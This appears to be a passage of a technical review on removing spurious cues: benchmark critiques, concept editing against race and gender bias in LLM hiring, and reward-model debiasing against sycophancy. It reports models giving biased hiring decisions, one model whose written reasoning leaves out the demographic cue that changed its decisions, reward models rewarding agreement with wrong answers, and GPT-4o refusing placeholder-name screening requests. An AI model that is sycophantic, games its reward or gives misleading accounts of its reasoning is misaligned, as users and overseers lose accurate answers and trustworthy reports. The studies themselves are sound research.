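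| Method | Where it uses group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | Nowhere | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| JTT | Validation data, for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| DFR | Validation data, for tuning and the last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | All training and validation data | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

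The methods that beat plain training by a wide margin all use labels for the spurious concept, even if only to choose settings. They also lose some average accuracy. DFR's average accuracy, with groups weighted by their share of the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments.

On DomainBed, an invariance penalty may be correcting a part of the model that already works, the representation. Kirichenko and colleagues cite independent work by Rosenfeld and colleagues (2022), which found that plainly trained representations also do well in new environments once the last layer is trained on data from those environments. The difficulty is weighting the features correctly without such data.

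Refitting the last layer also has limits. Image classifiers tend to go by texture when texture and shape conflict, and a standard network followed shape in only 21.4% of such cases. Refitting its last layer on images without their normal texture raised the figure to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. On a collection of artistic renditions of objects, refitting to reduce reliance on backgrounds helped only slightly, because backgrounds were not the main change.

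### Do the benchmarks test for reliance on a cue?

Across many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy in the training environments also have higher accuracy in the test environment. Researchers call this pattern *accuracy on the line*. Some took it as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice, which would explain why plain training is hard to beat.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the pattern reveals a fault in the benchmarks. In the worked example, the agreement rule beat the accuracy rule in training. If agreement matches the label 80% of the time in the test environment, the agreement rule still scores 80% there, against 75% for the accuracy rule. Plain training then looks like the better method, even though there has been a shift and the model relies entirely on a spurious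 concept. The accuracy rule does better only if agreement matches the label less than 75% of the time.

Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed accuracy on the line, so they consider those datasets misspecified for testing that reliance. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes the kind of case such datasets miss. A model learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from the chest tubes doctors insert to treat them, so it could overlook untreated patients, who needed the diagnosis most.

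Averages can hide such failures even in a benchmark that contains them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched the test examples for the largest subset on which models that did better in training did worse. They searched with one set of models and confirmed the result with others. The subset covered about 77% of the test images in a chest X-ray dataset, 47% of the comments in CivilComments and 25% of the images in Terra Incognita, but only 6% in PACS. On the X-rays, the correlation between training accuracy and test accuracy was 0.86 over the full test set and −0.60 over the subset.

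Any search for a negative correlation will tend to find one, so the size and content of the subsets matter more than their existence. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the search probably did not just pick out hard or mislabeled cases. In Terra Incognita, the search selected partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, and left out bobcats centered in the frame in daylight. These results are good evidence that plainly trained models rely on unstable cues despite their high average scores. They do not show that an invariance method would do better on the same examples.

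Accuracy on the line also depends on label quality. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained over 400 models on satellite images in which the region was spuriously linked to the label. With correct labels, accuracy under training and test conditions rose together. When they corrupted labels with probability 0.5 and the models fitted every training example, models that were more accurate under training conditions were less accurate under test conditions. When the models did not fit every training example, the relationship was positive again, but weaker.

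Their theorem for linear classifiers gives a reason. To memorize wrong labels, a classifier must put weight on many irrelevant features, and a shift that pushes against those weights can then overturn its predictions. More data may not help, because it brings more wrong labels to memorize. In their simulations with noisy labels, larger datasets improved accuracy under training conditions and reduced it after the shift. A benchmark can therefore contain a spurious correlation and still show accuracy on the line because its labels are clean.

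Benchmarks designed around spurious correlations have a different problem: they rank the same methods differently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) looked at published results for 22 methods and found that worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and on NICO++, another image benchmark, were negatively correlated. DFR was the best on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++.

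To find out why, Bell and colleagues measured how much of a benchmark's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They trained one model plainly and another with extra weight on the rarer groups, and compared how well each predicted the labels in the worst group:

K = log [P(correct labels | weighted model) / P(correct labels | plain model)].

A high K means discouraging use of the cue helps a lot. K was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++, where weighting made things worse. NICO++ is evidently hard for some reason other than spurious correlation, so a method that is good at removing a cue can still fail there.

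They then proposed three conditions for a valid benchmark: plain training does much worse on some groups than on others, different methods get different scores, and benchmarks with similar values of K rank methods similarly. A benchmark of ImageNet backgrounds failed all three, and MultiNLI failed the third. The third condition is an indirect test, since it depends on benchmarks agreeing with each other. Still, the methods that did consistently well across benchmarks were simple, such as reweighting or resampling the data, group DRO, and retraining the classifier.

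### Large pretrained models

In late 2025, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues wrote that researchers had still found no method that consistently beats plain training on DomainBed and WILDS. Scores have risen a lot, though. Plain training scored 41.2% on DomainNet in 2020, and an undated leaderboard, HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Domainnet*, lists several results between 62% and 66%. Nearly all the top entries start from CLIP, a model pretrained on web images and captions. They use much stronger networks than the 2020 study did, so pretraining probably accounts for most of the gain.

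Such scores are also harder to interpret. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) warns that web-scale datasets cover so many styles that they may already include the test environment. For example, sketches are not a new setting for a model that saw thousands of them in pretraining. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that pretrained weights leak information about the test data in the standard benchmarks too. Training from scratch would avoid the leak, but PACS and VLCS are too small for that, so the paper recommends starting from weights learned without labels.

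Some recent work reports gains over ordinary training in large models, again with extra information about the cues. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studies reward models that score answers about images. These models learned to judge partly from the text alone, a shortcut that researchers can measure by removing the images. A training method targeting this shortcut raised average accuracy across six shifted test conditions from 68.1% to 78.5%.

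*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests whether models can learn to resist spurious cues that nobody named in advance, which is closer to the original goal of invariance learning. The study fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on examples with many kinds of spurious cue, then tested them on other kinds. As the share of such examples in training rose, both models became more accurate on the unseen cues and less accurate on ordinary questions. Training on varied cues can thus help with new ones, but a developer would have to weigh the lost accuracy on ordinary questions against how often spurious cues mislead the model in use.

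No method wins everywhere, so *OOD-Chameleon* (Jiang and Teney, 2025) trains a system to choose a suitable algorithm for each dataset. Other researchers apply a method only to data that meet its assumptions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) looks for a spurious concept in language models, without labels for it, by taking the strongest single pattern in the training updates. This works only if the intended task is spread over many patterns, since otherwise the strongest one could belong to the task. The paper calls this its most demanding assumption and tests the method on three datasets chosen because its assumptions plausibly hold there.

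## Does removing race and gender keep decisions fair in new settings?

Developers of hiring models usually know in advance that the model should ignore race and gender, which makes these concepts a favorable case for erasure. Researchers have been trying to remove them from representations since the days of word embeddings.

The best-known early method is hard debiasing, which Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced in 2016. They measured a word's gender bias by its projection onto the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". For every word that isn't gendered by definition, they set this projection to zero and made the word equally close to both words in each of dozens of gendered pairs.

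Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that debiasing word vectors mostly hid their gender bias. They sorted the debiased vectors of the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias into two clusters, without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words correctly predicted the original bias of 88.9% of 4,000 others. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg warned that a résumé classifier could learn to prefer men from such associations without using gender explicitly.

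Their tests show that a later model could discriminate, but not that it will. When a language model makes the hiring decisions itself, researchers can measure those decisions directly.

### Anti-bias prompts in realistic settings

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés of IT workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed only the name and pronouns, to suggest that the candidate was Black or White and male or female. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

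With short prompts, these instructions kept the racial gap in interview rates to about 2 percentage points or less in all four open-weight models. The researchers then added the company's name, location and culture to the prompts, using Meta's public careers page. Under the same instructions, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. The largest gap in any setting was about 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and some single instructions left gaps of up to 15.

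Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés changed with the demographic cue, but its written reasoning contained no mention of race or gender. In one case, it accepted "Tamika Williams", citing her long experience and engineering degree, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, citing, among other things, an outdated format and a government background.

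All of these gaps favored Black and female candidates, even after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on matched profiles for about 6,000 real job postings. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the opposite bias, favoring White names by 2.1 points. The models released since then either had no significant gap or favored Black names, by at most 3 points. Correcting for the older bias would therefore make many newer models more biased, which is a reason to neutralize race instead of pushing decisions toward one group.

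### How affine concept editing works

Karvonen and Marks neutralize race and gender with *affine concept editing*. At each layer, the procedure for one concept is:

1. Run the model on inputs from two groups, such as prompts with Black names and prompts with White names, and average the activations of each group over all token positions. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the whitened direction u.
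3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction, b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
4. When the model is in use, move every activation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

The edit applies to every token at every layer, and it handles race and gender together by subtracting a term for each.

Suppose the group averages are (3, 5) and (1, 1), and the standard deviations of the two coordinates are 1 and 4. The averages differ by (2, 4). Dividing each coordinate of this difference by its standard deviation gives (2, 1), which puts less weight on the noisier second coordinate. Scaled to length 1, this is the direction u, about (0.89, 0.45). The edit moves the averages to (1.4, 4.2) and (2.6, 1.8), which have the same component along u.

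The two averages still differ. Without the division in step 2, both would have moved to (2, 3). Affine concept editing with a whitened direction therefore does not generally achieve linear guardedness, so the argument for using it has to be based on how edited models behave.

Moving activations to a midpoint is less disruptive than setting the component to zero, which can produce activations unlike any the model normally computes. In preliminary tests, zeroing worked for Mistral and Gemma-2 but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

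### From synthetic scenarios to real résumés

Karvonen and Marks computed the directions from short scenarios a language model had written about topics such as hiring and credit, then applied the edit to the real résumés. The gap usually fell below 1 point and was always below 2.5, including in a highly selective hiring process at General Motors.

The edit also worked when only a candidate's college suggested their race. The researchers removed the names and added a line about membership in a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one in the same cities (Georgetown or Emory). The models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit reduced this gap to low levels. This is fairly good evidence that race contributed to the gap, because directions computed from other cues in other texts removed most of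 it. Prestige and region may also have contributed, since a college suggests those too.

Both results come from tests in new settings and are among the more encouraging for erasure. The side effects varied by model. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the share of candidates the model accepted in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
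|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Correcting bias can't fully explain the change in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate, although Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to it. If two groups of equal size differ by 12 points and the edit brings both to a rate in between, the overall rate changes by at most 6 points. Gemma's rose by 13.5, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient in general. In the simple setting, where there was little bias to correct, no model's acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

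### Why an earlier edit transferred poorly

Karvonen and Marks chose synthetic training data partly because erasure had transferred badly between prompts in an earlier experiment (Nguyen and Tan, 2025, *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*). Nguyen and Tan had two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, make decisions about fictional university and job applicants whose names suggested that they were Asian, Black, Latino or White.

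*Distributed alignment search* finds where a model represents race. It replaces part of one applicant's representation with the corresponding part of another's, and adjusts which part it swaps until the model decides as it would have if the first applicant had the second one's name. In Gemma, a subspace of 500 dimensions, out of 2,048, at the last token of a single layer worked best. The edit replaces each applicant's values in this subspace with the average over all races.

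They measured bias by how much the yes-or-no decision varied across the four races for the same qualifications, on a scale from 0 to 50. The table shows the results for Gemma.

| Where the subspace was found | Where it was used | Bias before | Bias after | Change in acceptance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Admissions | 13.5 | 5.8 | +5.0 |
| Admissions | Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4.3 |
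| Admissions, profile in prose | Admissions, profile as a list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37.2 |
| Admissions, profile as a list | Admissions, profile in prose | 10.9 | 6.4 | +2.1 |
| Admissions, race implied | Admissions, race stated | 22.3 | 4.8 | +20.5 |

The edit transferred from admissions to hiring but not from prose to a bulleted list, where Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 41% to about 4%. Measured bias fell too, because acceptance rates can't differ much between groups when the model rejects nearly everyone. When the prompt stated race, replacing the whole representation with an average worked about as well as the edit, so targeting the race subspace added little. In Llama, the edit failed even on the hiring task Nguyen and Tan had fitted it to. Acceptance rose from 50% to 85% for White applicants and fell from 83% to 20% for Asian applicants.

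Several differences between the two experiments could explain the contrast:

- **The size of the edit.** Affine concept editing removes one direction per concept at each layer. The race subspace took up about a quarter of Gemma's representation at one layer, so it probably contained much besides race.
- **The way of finding race.** The search looked for whatever changed the final decision, at the point where the model was about to answer. The subspace may therefore have mixed race with the decision itself, and averaging it could push everyone toward the same answer. Group averages over many scenarios and tokens depend less on any single decision.
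- **The models.** Those that Karvonen and Marks edited have 12 to 27 billion parameters. The smaller models were erratic even without edits. Telling Gemma 2B not to discriminate more than doubled its bias in hiring, and other fairness instructions made it reject everyone.

The prompts differed in selectivity as well as format. The prose version told Gemma to be very selective and gave an acceptance rate of 1%, while the list version gave a rate of 20%. This difference may explain some of the failure. Neither experiment varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which of them an edit needs to get right.

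### Proxies that remain without a name

An employer can also erase names from the model's input, but this leaves *demographic proxies*, which are details that suggest a person's race or gender without stating it.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues measured how much such details reveal in Singapore. They wrote 100 résumés without names and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men and women. A model could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from languages alone, but it needed the other details to identify gender. Its F1 score for gender, a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect, was 0.47 with languages only, 0.77 with activities added, and 0.98 with all four kinds of detail.

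Across 18 models, résumés with details suggesting the candidate was a Chinese man most often ranked highest, and those suggesting a Malay or Indian woman tended to rank lowest. Asking the models for a short explanation did not reliably make the rankings fairer. Some of the résumé details, such as a robotics club, could be relevant to a job. But résumés that differed only in a language no employer had asked for also received different outcomes.

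Deleting the language field from a résumé doesn't reliably hide the candidate's background from a model. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) gave every résumé the same language entry and varied only the prose about community work and interests. Nine models still identified the intended background 76% of the time on average. With the faintest cues, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% across models.

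Yet these cues had almost no effect on the models' scores. Any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100. A large gap appeared when Chen and Xiao made the models choose between two equally qualified candidates. When they allowed ties, the gap disappeared, and most models called a tie at least 94% of the time. A test that forces a choice can therefore suggest discrimination where there is little.

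Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, compared telling models to ignore name and gender with removing the name, using 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. Five models scored résumés with female names an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. The instruction did not significantly reduce this difference. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of it, which was inevitable because the male and female versions were then word-for-word identical. The result shows that the name carried the bias in these résumés, but not what would happen if hobbies or activities also suggested gender. GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder had replaced the name.

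None of these three studies edited a model's internal representations. The college test is the closest evidence on whether such an edit can handle proxies, and it added a single line to each résumé. A direction computed from names might miss some of what languages and hobbies convey, especially for groups other than the Black and White Americans that Karvonen and Marks studied.

### What equal interview rates show

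When two versions of a résumé differ only in a demographic cue, a gap in interview rates shows that the cue affected decisions. The absence of a gap is weaker evidence that the cue had no effect, because changes in opposite directions can cancel. In the study by Gao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B favored Black names by 3 points overall, but it gave different answers to the two candidates in about 15% of pairs, and most of those differences canceled in the average.

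Equal rates also don't show that a model picks the better candidate. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs in which one candidate had all the other's qualifications plus one to three more. When the difference was one qualification, Gemma-3 12B chose the better candidate 74% to 82% of the time, depending on which model had written the résumés. When it was three, the model did so at least 96% of the time. Most of its errors were refusals to choose. This is the same model that became more lenient and lost 3.7 points on MMLU after affine concept editing. Running this kind of test before and after the edit could show whether the model also became worse at judging qualifications.

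Real applicants, unlike matched résumés, differ in education and experience, and these differences can correlate with race. *PopResume* (2026) therefore separates a protected attribute's effect on a résumé's score into the effect through job qualifications and the effect through proxies such as name and address. A model could select two groups for interviews at equal rates because these effects cancel, or at unequal rates even though it ignores every proxy, because the groups' qualifications differ.

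A model that is fair in one kind of decision may not be fair in another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1% to 2.8%, whereas the interview gaps above mostly favored women. Part of the difference came from adjectives the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. With identical adjectives, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimates in half of the combinations of model and recruiter role tested. Affine concept editing moves both groups to a midpoint, so in principle it could reduce a gap in either direction, but Karvonen and Marks tested it only on interview decisions.

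## Does removing sycophancy cues from a reward model produce a less sycophantic assistant?

Karvonen and Marks edited the model that made the hiring decisions. To reduce sycophancy, developers can also intervene earlier, by editing the reward model whose scores are used to train the assistant.

The training of a reward model usually assumes that raters choose between two responses, A and B, with a probability that depends on the scores r:

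P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose one response in each pair contains the phrase "Yes, you are right" and raters prefer that response 80% of the time. If the responses don't otherwise differ, the best-fitting bonus for the phrase is ln 4, about 1.39 points, because σ(1.39) = 0.8.

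Developers then tune the assistant to maximize its average score, minus a penalty of strength κ for departing from its original behavior. All else being equal, the assistant does best under this objective if the odds of its using a phrase with bonus b are multiplied by e^(b/κ). With κ = 0.5, the odds of "Yes, you are right." rise 16-fold, so an assistant that used the phrase half of the time before tuning would use it 94% of the time afterward. With κ = 0.1, the odds rise about a million-fold, so even a moderate bonus can lead the assistant to use the phrase almost every time.

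Current reward models favor agreement with the user. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested each of five reward models on questions it could answer correctly on its own. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored that answer on 24% to 63% of these questions.

Researchers have tried to remove a reward model's preference for sycophantic answers by subtracting a penalty from the score, by editing the model's activations, and by changing how the model is trained. Most then tested only the reward model. Two teams looked at what an assistant wrote, but one measured the tone of its comments on poems and the other its use of a planted phrase. Neither tested whether the assistant became more willing to correct a user's false claim, so whether these methods make an assistant less sycophantic is still largely an open question.

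### Subtracting a sycophancy score

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe on a reward model's activations to tell sycophantic responses from others. They then subtracted the probe's score S from the reward R:

R′ = R − λS.

They chose λ so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the reward did across 32 responses to the same prompt.

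A probe trained only on opinion questions, where every agreeing answer counted as sycophantic, learned to penalize all agreement. To help the probe distinguish sycophancy from ordinary agreement, Papadatos and Freedman added questions about whether a film review was positive or negative, and labeled an answer sycophantic only if the user and the assistant were both wrong. These questions made up half of the roughly 400 examples, and the rest were open-ended questions and comments on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike.

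In the main test, a language model wrote up to 32 comments on a poem after the user had given an opinion of it, and the reward model selected the comment with the highest score (*best-of-N sampling*). GPT-4 judged whether the selected comment was more positive than one written without knowledge of the user's opinion. Sycophancy was measured as the difference in how often this happened between users who liked the poem and users who disliked it.

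With the reward model UltraRM, choosing from more comments widened the gap under the original reward and narrowed it under the penalized one. With another reward model, Starling-RM, the gap narrowed even without the penalty, so a reward model does not always encourage this form of sycophancy. Adding the penalty narrowed the gap further.

The test closely resembled the probe's training data, which included comments on other poems. Papadatos and Freedman compared the new reward model with the unmodified one, and did not train an assistant on the new reward. The probe also gave higher scores to sycophantic answers on a political quiz absent from its training data, which is some evidence that it recognizes a new form of sycophancy. But in its training data, the sycophantic comments on poems were positive or negative, while the non-sycophantic ones were more neutral. The probe may therefore partly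 penalize strong opinions, which would also narrow the gap.

### Projecting out a direction

Fein and colleagues removed biases with the simple projection described earlier, which they applied to the reward model's final-layer activation h at the last token. This is closer to a probe penalty than it looks. The last step of a reward model is usually linear, so the score is w·h for some weights w. Once the projection has removed the component along a concept direction p of length 1, the score is

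w·h − (w·p)(p·h),

which is the original reward minus a probe's score, with the strength of the penalty fixed at w·p.

The projection worked well for some simple cues. Several newer reward models penalize long answers, perhaps because their developers overcorrected an earlier preference for them. One, AllenAI-Llama-8B, scored a correct solution to a math problem above a wrong one 81.2% of the time, but only 56.2% when the correct solution was made wordier. Projecting out a length direction raised accuracy on the wordier solutions to 75.5%. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the five models' accuracy by 23 points on average. After the projection, it changed each model's accuracy by less than 4 points in either direction. Projecting out length, position and uncertainty together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, only from 70.1%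 to 69.3%.

Fein and colleagues computed the sycophancy direction from answers that agreed or disagreed with the user's suggestion. In the table, *false agreement* is how often a wrong suggestion made the reward model choose a wrong answer on questions it had got right without a suggestion. *Helpful agreement* is how often a correct suggestion led it to the right answer on questions it had got wrong without one. The figures are averages over four sets of questions.

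| Reward model | False agreement before | After | Helpful agreement before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% | 64.4% | 43.5% | 29.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6% | 34.8% | 47.3% | 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8% | 18.3% | 43.6% | 25.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9% | 50.1% | 81.8% | 28.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3% | 24.5% | 39.2% | 26.5% |

The problem with the projection is that it removed much more helpful agreement than false agreement. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, it cut helpful agreement by 54 points and false agreement by 2. A fall in helpful agreement is not a failure in itself, because a reward model unaffected by suggestions would score zero on both measures.

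Fein and colleagues also found that linear classifiers could not cleanly separate sycophantic from genuine agreement in any of the five reward models. Vennemeyer and colleagues, by contrast, found nearly perpendicular directions for the two in one model's later layers. The studies used different models and prompts, so the reason for the discrepancy is unclear. If the two kinds of agreement are not linearly separable in these reward models, choosing a better single direction would not help much.

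Fein and colleagues tested the edited reward model for sycophancy on new questions in the same format as those used to find the direction, and compared it with the unedited reward model. They did not test an assistant for sycophancy.

### Causal reward modeling

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, add a penalty while the reward model is training. Their aim is counterfactual invariance, and like Veitch and colleagues they enforce a necessary condition for it, the independence of reward and cue:

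loss = preference loss + λ · MMD(rewards with the cue, rewards without it).

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the squared difference between a function's averages on the two distributions, using the function from a large family that makes this difference largest. Suppose responses with the phrase score 0 or 2 equally often, and responses without it always score 1. Both groups average 1, so comparing means would miss the difference. But a function that peaks at 1 and falls off on either side has a higher average for the responses without the phrase, so the MMD is above zero. For a cue with many values, such as length, Wang and colleagues sort the responses into bins and add up the MMDs between all pairs of bins.

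The experiments used two versions of the penalty. The *unconditional* penalty compares all responses that have the cue with all responses that lack it. The *conditional* penalty makes this comparison separately within the preferred responses and within the rejected ones.

The difference matters in their test of sycophancy, which added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred response in 80% of pairs and the rejected response in the other 20%. Suppose an ideal reward model ignores the phrase and gives every preferred response 1 point and every rejected response 0. In 100 pairs, 80 of the 100 responses with the phrase are preferred, so their average reward is 0.8, while the average for the 100 responses without it is 0.2. The unconditional penalty therefore penalizes the ideal model. Just to make the averages equal, the model would have to deduct 0.6 points for the phrase or become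 worse at telling good responses from bad. The conditional penalty is zero because all preferred responses score 1 and all rejected responses score 0, with or without the phrase.

This matches the theory of Veitch and colleagues, because the researchers used the label to decide where to put the phrase. Real human ratings have the opposite causal direction, so the conditional version's advantage may not carry over.

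Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B as an assistant with each reward model. They then sampled 50 responses to each test prompt and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. The last column below gives the calculated rate of use per response that would produce each result if every response had the same independent chance of containing the phrase.

| Reward model | Prompts with the phrase in all 50 responses | Implied use per response |
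|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 92.67% | 99.8% |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.64% | 99.1% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% | 96.8% |

Prompts surely differ, so the true rates may be much lower than those in the last column. But the paper's measure can fall steeply while the assistant still uses the phrase in almost every response, because a single response without it removes a prompt from the count.

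The test also provides little evidence about false agreement. In the paper's prompt template, the user suggests the *correct* answer and adds "but I'm really not sure", so the reply "Yes, you are right." is true. The experiment is a same-kind test that uses the planted phrase and compares the penalty with plain training on the same data. It shows that the penalty weakened a verbal habit the researchers had introduced.

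#### Concepts in reviews

Wang and colleagues ran a second test on reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon. They edited the training data so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food, and trained assistants to label reviews positive or negative. Their bias score is above zero if the assistant tends to answer "positive" when the concept is present, and below zero if it tends to answer "negative". For each dataset, the table shows the absolute value of this score and the accuracy on reviews that mention the concept, both averaged over three concepts.

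| Reviews | Plain training: accuracy, bias | Unconditional: accuracy, bias | Conditional: accuracy, bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1%, 13.9 | 97.7%, 3.8 | 98.6%, 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9%, 18.2 | 88.0%, 11.7 | 57.6%, 6.2 |
| Amazon | 67.0%, 9.9 | 65.3%, 2.3 | 82.4%, 1.8 |

On IMDB, the conditional version had the lowest bias but was 16 points less accurate than plain training. Its accuracy was 57.6%, not far above the 50% expected from random answers, which would also show no bias. The unconditional version gained 14 points on IMDB but did slightly worse than plain training on Amazon. Wang and colleagues leave the reasons for this trade-off to future work, and a developer could not have told from the Yelp results which version to use on the other reviews. These tests do not involve sycophancy. They use the same concepts and sources as the training data, and the baseline is again plain training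 on that data.

#### Discrimination on a new task

Only the paper's discrimination test uses a new task. The reward models learned from about 35,000 ordinary conversations that mentioned demographic groups, with a penalty for depending on the group. The assistants then faced decisions such as whether a patient should have priority for a kidney transplant. Scores closer to zero mean a person's demographics affected the decision less.

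| Reward model | Demographics stated | Demographics implied | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.018 | 0.224 | 0.121 |
| Unconditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.107 | 0.058 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.158 | 0.084 |

The unconditional penalty halved the overall score compared with plain training on the same data. This is better evidence of generalization than the test with the planted phrase. But most of the gain came from age. When the case only implied the person's demographics, the effect of age fell from 0.261 to 0.036, while the effect of race fell only from 0.230 to 0.213. The conditional penalty increased the effect of gender in those cases from 0.181 to 0.264.

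### Limiting information about the cue

MMD compares the distributions of rewards. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, work on the representation from which the reward model computes its scores. Their method, called DIR, aims to maximize

I(preference; responses) − λ · I(preference; cue),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and "preference" means the reward model's prediction of which response the rater chose.

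Nobody can compute the second term exactly, so a small network estimates an upper bound. The network predicts which response has the cue from the difference between the two responses' representations. The penalty is the log-probability that it gives to the true answer, minus the average log-probability that it gives to answers taken from other pairs. If the representation has no information about the cue, the two are equal and the penalty is zero. The network and the reward model take turns training, so the estimate stays current as the representation changes. Unlike a correlation, mutual information captures nonlinear links, but the bound is only as accurate as the small network's predictions.

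Like the unconditional penalty, this one conflicts somewhat with training a good reward model when the cue correlates with the raters' choices, so λ has to balance the two aims.

Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to one response in part of a dataset of human preferences. In the settings shown below, the phrase appeared in the preferred response in 70% of the altered pairs. They measured how often each reward model picked the better response, first on unaltered test pairs and then with the phrase added to the worse response. InfoRM is an earlier method that limits how much information the representation can hold, without targeting a specific cue.

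| Share of training pairs altered | Plain training: unaltered, phrase added | InfoRM: unaltered, phrase added | DIR: unaltered, phrase added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.2%, 83.1% | 86.0%, 86.6% | 87.5%, 85.1% |
| 40% | 84.4%, 82.6% | 86.3%, 87.2% | 87.4%, 88.6% |
| 80% | 86.4%, 79.7% | 86.4%, 84.0% | 87.2%, 86.2% |

This is a reversed-cue test with the planted phrase, and one baseline is plain training on the same data. DIR clearly helped when most of the pairs were altered. In the other rows, the phrase lowered the score from plain training by only about 2 points, so DIR had little to correct. Li and colleagues did not compare DIR with causal reward modeling, whose code was not public, and they did not train an assistant in this test.

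They did train assistants with reward models after removing length as a cue. With Llama 3.1 8B, DIR raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 62.8% to 66.2%, compared with 63.3% for a standard reward model. The assistant's answers also became shorter, at 679 tokens instead of 754. So a debiased reward model can improve an assistant's general abilities, but length is a much simpler cue than sycophancy.

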